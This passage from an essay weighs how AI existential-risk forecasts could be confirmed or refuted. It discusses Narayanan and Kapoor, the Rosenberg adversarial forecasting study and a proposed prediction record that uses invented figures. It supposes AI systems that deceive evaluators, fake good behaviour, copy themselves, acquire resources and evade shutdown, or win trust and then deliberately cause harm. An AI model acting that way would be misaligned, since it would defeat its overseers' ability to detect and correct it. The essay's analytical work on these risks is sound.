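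Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the probabilities given for existential risk from AI, which they regard as personal judgements without a foundation. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but existential risk from AI has no past cases and no precise model. They compare it to the risk from asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either 0 or 1, and further measurements showed which. In their view, the risk of catastrophic misalignment may also turn out to have been zero.

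The defenders' best argument is that, as with the repaired dam, the absence of harm after a successful response cannot show that the warning was wrong. It would also be perverse to demand as proof a catastrophe that would kill the people demanding it. And action is still needed even if the probability is low. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying were both "too damn high", so they should lead to the same policy.

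Each side's beliefs about precautions weaken its favourite argument. Many defenders say that present safeguards are hopelessly inadequate. If they are right, the safeguards cannot explain why no catastrophe happened by a stated date, and its absence should count almost fully against the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary defences, such as better cybersecurity and stronger protection for infrastructure, would also protect people from a misaligned AI. If so, they can't treat the absence of a catastrophe as strong evidence that misalignment was never a danger. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that controlling AI systems would be enough without aligning them, so the two sides openly disagree about the remedy.

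The forecasts also already account for some of the response. Rosenberg and colleagues report that six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the study, and that three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention. Someone who went from 25% to 20% for that reason has already counted the response as reducing the risk by five percentage points. If no catastrophe comes, that person should be scored on the 20%, without a second reduction for the same response.

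Defenders can answer the complaint about deception fairly simply, if they accept that evidence can also count against their case. If finding deception would make someone more confident in the case, then looking hard for it and finding none must make that person less confident. A defender who thinks good behaviour proves nothing, because dangerous systems would fake it, cannot also treat bad behaviour as strong confirmation.

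Narayanan and Kapoor must accept a similar weakness in their position. They can call any incident that developers eventually contain an engineering problem, and developers have been able to contain every incident so far. But if a system passed its early tests, won people's trust, and then deliberately caused great harm in an important job, that would be strong evidence against their account of why misalignment is unlikely to be catastrophic. *AI is not normal technology* argues that some of their other predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, have already failed or soon will. Those failures would show that they underestimated AI, but not that AI will kill everyone.

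### What would change each side's mind

The 2023 study looked for events by 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was evaluators concluding that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If that happens, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk rises from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant's estimate is 25% if it happens and about 23% if it does not.

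We can calculate the likelihood ratios behind these changes by treating each group's medians as one person's beliefs. The sceptic thinks such a finding is about nine times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. For the concerned participant, the ratio is only about 1.1. The concerned group expects AI to develop these abilities in many worlds that avoid catastrophe, so it should not treat the finding as strong confirmation. The finding would surprise the sceptics much more, but even then they would put the risk at 1%.

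Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, and they found nothing that would close much more of it by 2030. For both groups, the most informative question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds, which suggests that neither side expects a single event to settle the matter. Participants on both sides could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding does not fully explain the disagreement.

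A moderate disaster might not settle it either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters dominated the sceptical group in 2023, but they expect such an event at least as strongly as the experts do, so it would be poor evidence that the warnings of extinction were right, though people will surely cite it as proof.

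### What to record now

The time to agree on a test is before anyone knows the result. A record for the case could look like this, again with invented figures:

- **Condition:** companies keep training more capable systems, and no enforced international agreement limits them.
- **Response:** if the case is right, company safeguards and short pauses remove at most 20% of the risk, and an enforced international halt removes 60%.
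- **Expected signs:** by the end of 2030, independent evaluators conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. This has a probability of 0.6 if the case is right and 0.2 if it is wrong.
- **Date:** the end of 2045 for the catastrophe, with a probability of 0.5 if the case is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

If the case starts with a probability of 0.3, the evaluators' finding would raise it to 0.56, and a proper search that found nothing would lower it to 0.18. The absence of a catastrophe would lower it by the same amount if no precautions had been taken, but that evidence would come fifteen years later. Precautions are also less likely to obscure the evaluators' result, because evaluators can test models with the safeguards off.

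Critics should fill in the same form. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written by a sceptic, does something similar, which is welcome. It predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. But "scary" is too vague. Some readers will think the Hugging Face attack has already refuted the prediction, and others will think it was an ordinary security breach.

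The signs must be measurable. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong". Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by counting, in a fixed set of tests, how often a model deceives them or strays from its task. They should also publish the tests in which nothing went wrong, because otherwise every published result will look like a warning.

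Even a good record of predicting these signs would not show that a group can predict existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* concedes that it is unclear how far people should trust a group about 2100 because it was right about 2030. Someone who accurately predicts what AI systems will do in tests may still be bad at predicting whether humanity will survive those systems.

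The companies' response is the part of the record most likely to be lost. Only they know exactly which training they stopped, for how long, and what they changed before starting again. If they publish this now, people in 2045 will be able to judge how much difference the response made. Otherwise, those people may have to rely on being told that the problem was fixed, as Italy's Y2K coordinator did.
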